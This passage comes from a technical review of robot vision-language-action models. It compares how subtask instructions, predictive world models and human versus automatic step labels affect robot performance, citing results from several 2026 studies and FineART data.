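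π0.7 keeps the whole-task instruction alongside the subtask, and training randomly omits parts of this information so that the model can work without them. This is a broader version of the mixing that helped in RoboTwin. Removing the notes on speed and quality lowered performance on every task in one comparison, including espresso making and laundry folding. FineART's episodes also come with notes on quality and success, but they are not among the training inputs that Choghari and colleagues list for FineART-VLA.

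For some long tasks, such as replacing a bin bag, a person gives π0.7 only a brief instruction. A learned planner can still supply written steps, so this doesn't prove that they are unnecessary. For unfamiliar tasks, such as loading a sweet potato into an air fryer, a person coaches the robot step by step. The team can then train the planner on that coaching so that the robot can do the task alone.

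Other models predict how a scene will change. *PLaW-VLA* (2026) describes one that learns from videos of people and robots and predicts in a compressed form instead of drawing full images. It beat π0.5 by 11.8 percentage points on a set of long RoboTwin tasks. This shows that prediction can also help robots with long tasks, but the public π0.5 doesn't write subtasks. If that was the version tested, the result is little evidence of whether prediction works better than written steps.

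The benefit of such predictions may also come mainly from training. *Dreaming when Necessary* (2026) cites a finding from an earlier model, Fast-WAM, that learning from video helped more than generating future scenes while the robot worked. Black and colleagues found a similar result for language, with π0.5 keeping much of its advantage when it stopped writing subtasks. In both cases, a developer might get most of the improvement without slowing the robot down.

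The two approaches can also work together. *τ0-VLA* (2026) describes a system that proposes several written subtasks, predicts the result of each and compares them before the robot moves. The paper describes choosing the next subtask as the main obstacle in long tasks. A similar check in FineART-VLA might catch an instruction to close the pencil case around the gripper.

### Can software replace human annotators?

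Software-written labels are cheap. Kim and colleagues paid about $0.0011 for each description, so describing all 533,913 FineART steps once would cost about $590. But their clips already had start and end times, so that price covers only the wording. Finding those times is harder, as the poor score of LeRobot's automatic command showed.

Accuracy depends on what the software has to identify. In *Physical Words* (2026), a GPT model divided recordings into basic actions and chose a label for each from a fixed list. Its labels matched human ones in 95% of 500 samples. Many of the errors involved incidental movements, such as a finger's tap on the table, which the model labelled "click".

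*Automatic Labelling for Bimanual Mobile Manipulation* describes a method that finds boundaries from the robot's recorded movements and uses a vision-language model only for the descriptions. Nine reviewers accepted 90.5% of the time divisions but only 78.7% of the arm labels. These figures could be somewhat too high, because people may accept a suggested label that they would not have written themselves.

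Finer details are harder still. GPT-5.4 correctly answered 60.2% of questions about details such as contact, direction and the final position of objects. Hu and colleagues trained a model on their human-checked descriptions, and it answered 68.2% correctly. They still recommend human checking.

*ProcVLM* (2026) reports the strictest test, which checked automatic labels on 92,465 recordings. A recording passed only if every description and every boundary was correct. In DROID, an open dataset of single-arm recordings, 33.44% passed. This result conflicts less with the 95% figure than it seems to, because labelling errors add up over a recording, just as a robot's mistakes add up over a long task.

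Many groups therefore divide the work between people and software:

- In *HEIR* (2026), people mark the type and boundaries of each subtask, and GPT-5.6 writes the descriptions.
- In *MachEmbodied-U0* (2026), GPT-5.5 finds, refines and checks the steps, and people review the cases it cannot resolve.
- In *ActMem* (2026), a model chooses from a fixed list of phrases for the real-robot tasks, and people check a sample.

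Large training sets rely more on software for labelling. *From Foundation to Application* (2026) describes fully automatic labelling of an entire pre-training dataset. *PDRVLA* (2026) covers 20,101 hours, nearly twelve times as many as FineART, by reusing existing step labels and generating the rest. *Critic in the Loop* (2026), however, warns that such methods are prone to "severe hallucinations" in real deployments.

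*ProcVLM* suggests a sensible compromise between automatic and human labelling. Its model, which estimates how far a robot has got with a task, trained first on a large set of automatic labels and then on about 15,000 recordings that people had approved. The first stage improved results on both familiar and unfamiliar data. The second made the model's boundaries and progress estimates more precise, mainly on familiar data. Software can probably supply most labels for broad early training, while human work matters more for exact boundaries, fine distinctions and the final stage.

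None of these studies trained the same robot model on human and automatic labels for the same recordings and then compared how well it performed. FineART makes that experiment possible, and it would test whether Scale's more expensive annotations make a robot better at its tasks. At the prices used earlier, relabelling the dataset would cost about $2,500 and a new training run about $4,000.

### How far the results can be compared

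The studies agree that richer language in training can help a robot, especially when the instruction has to distinguish between objects, places or ways of moving. The benefit is less consistent on simple tasks. Several also identify the choice of the next step as a weak point, although π0.5's planner did well on familiar tasks. Beyond that, their numbers measure different things:

| Study | Robot | Label | Main score |
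|---|---|---|---|
| Choghari and colleagues | real, two fixed arms | one step, median 8.6 seconds | whole task completed |
| Hu and colleagues | simulated and real, two arms | about 97 words per recording | completion in simulation, partial credit on the real robot |
| Kim and colleagues | simulated | up to two sentences per clip | whole task completed |
| Black and colleagues | real, mobile, two arms | one short step | partial credit |
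| Shi and colleagues | three real robots | one skill, usually 1 to 3 seconds | correct commands and objects placed |

FineART's 68-point gain in the donut test comes from one task that depends entirely on a position word, so it should not be compared with an average over many ordinary tasks. FineART's six-task average is a fairer comparison. Subtask training raised that average by 2 points with knowledge insulation and about 7 without it. These gains are similar to the 5 points Kim and colleagues gained with their second model, and smaller than the 11 to 15 points from mixed instructions in RoboTwin.
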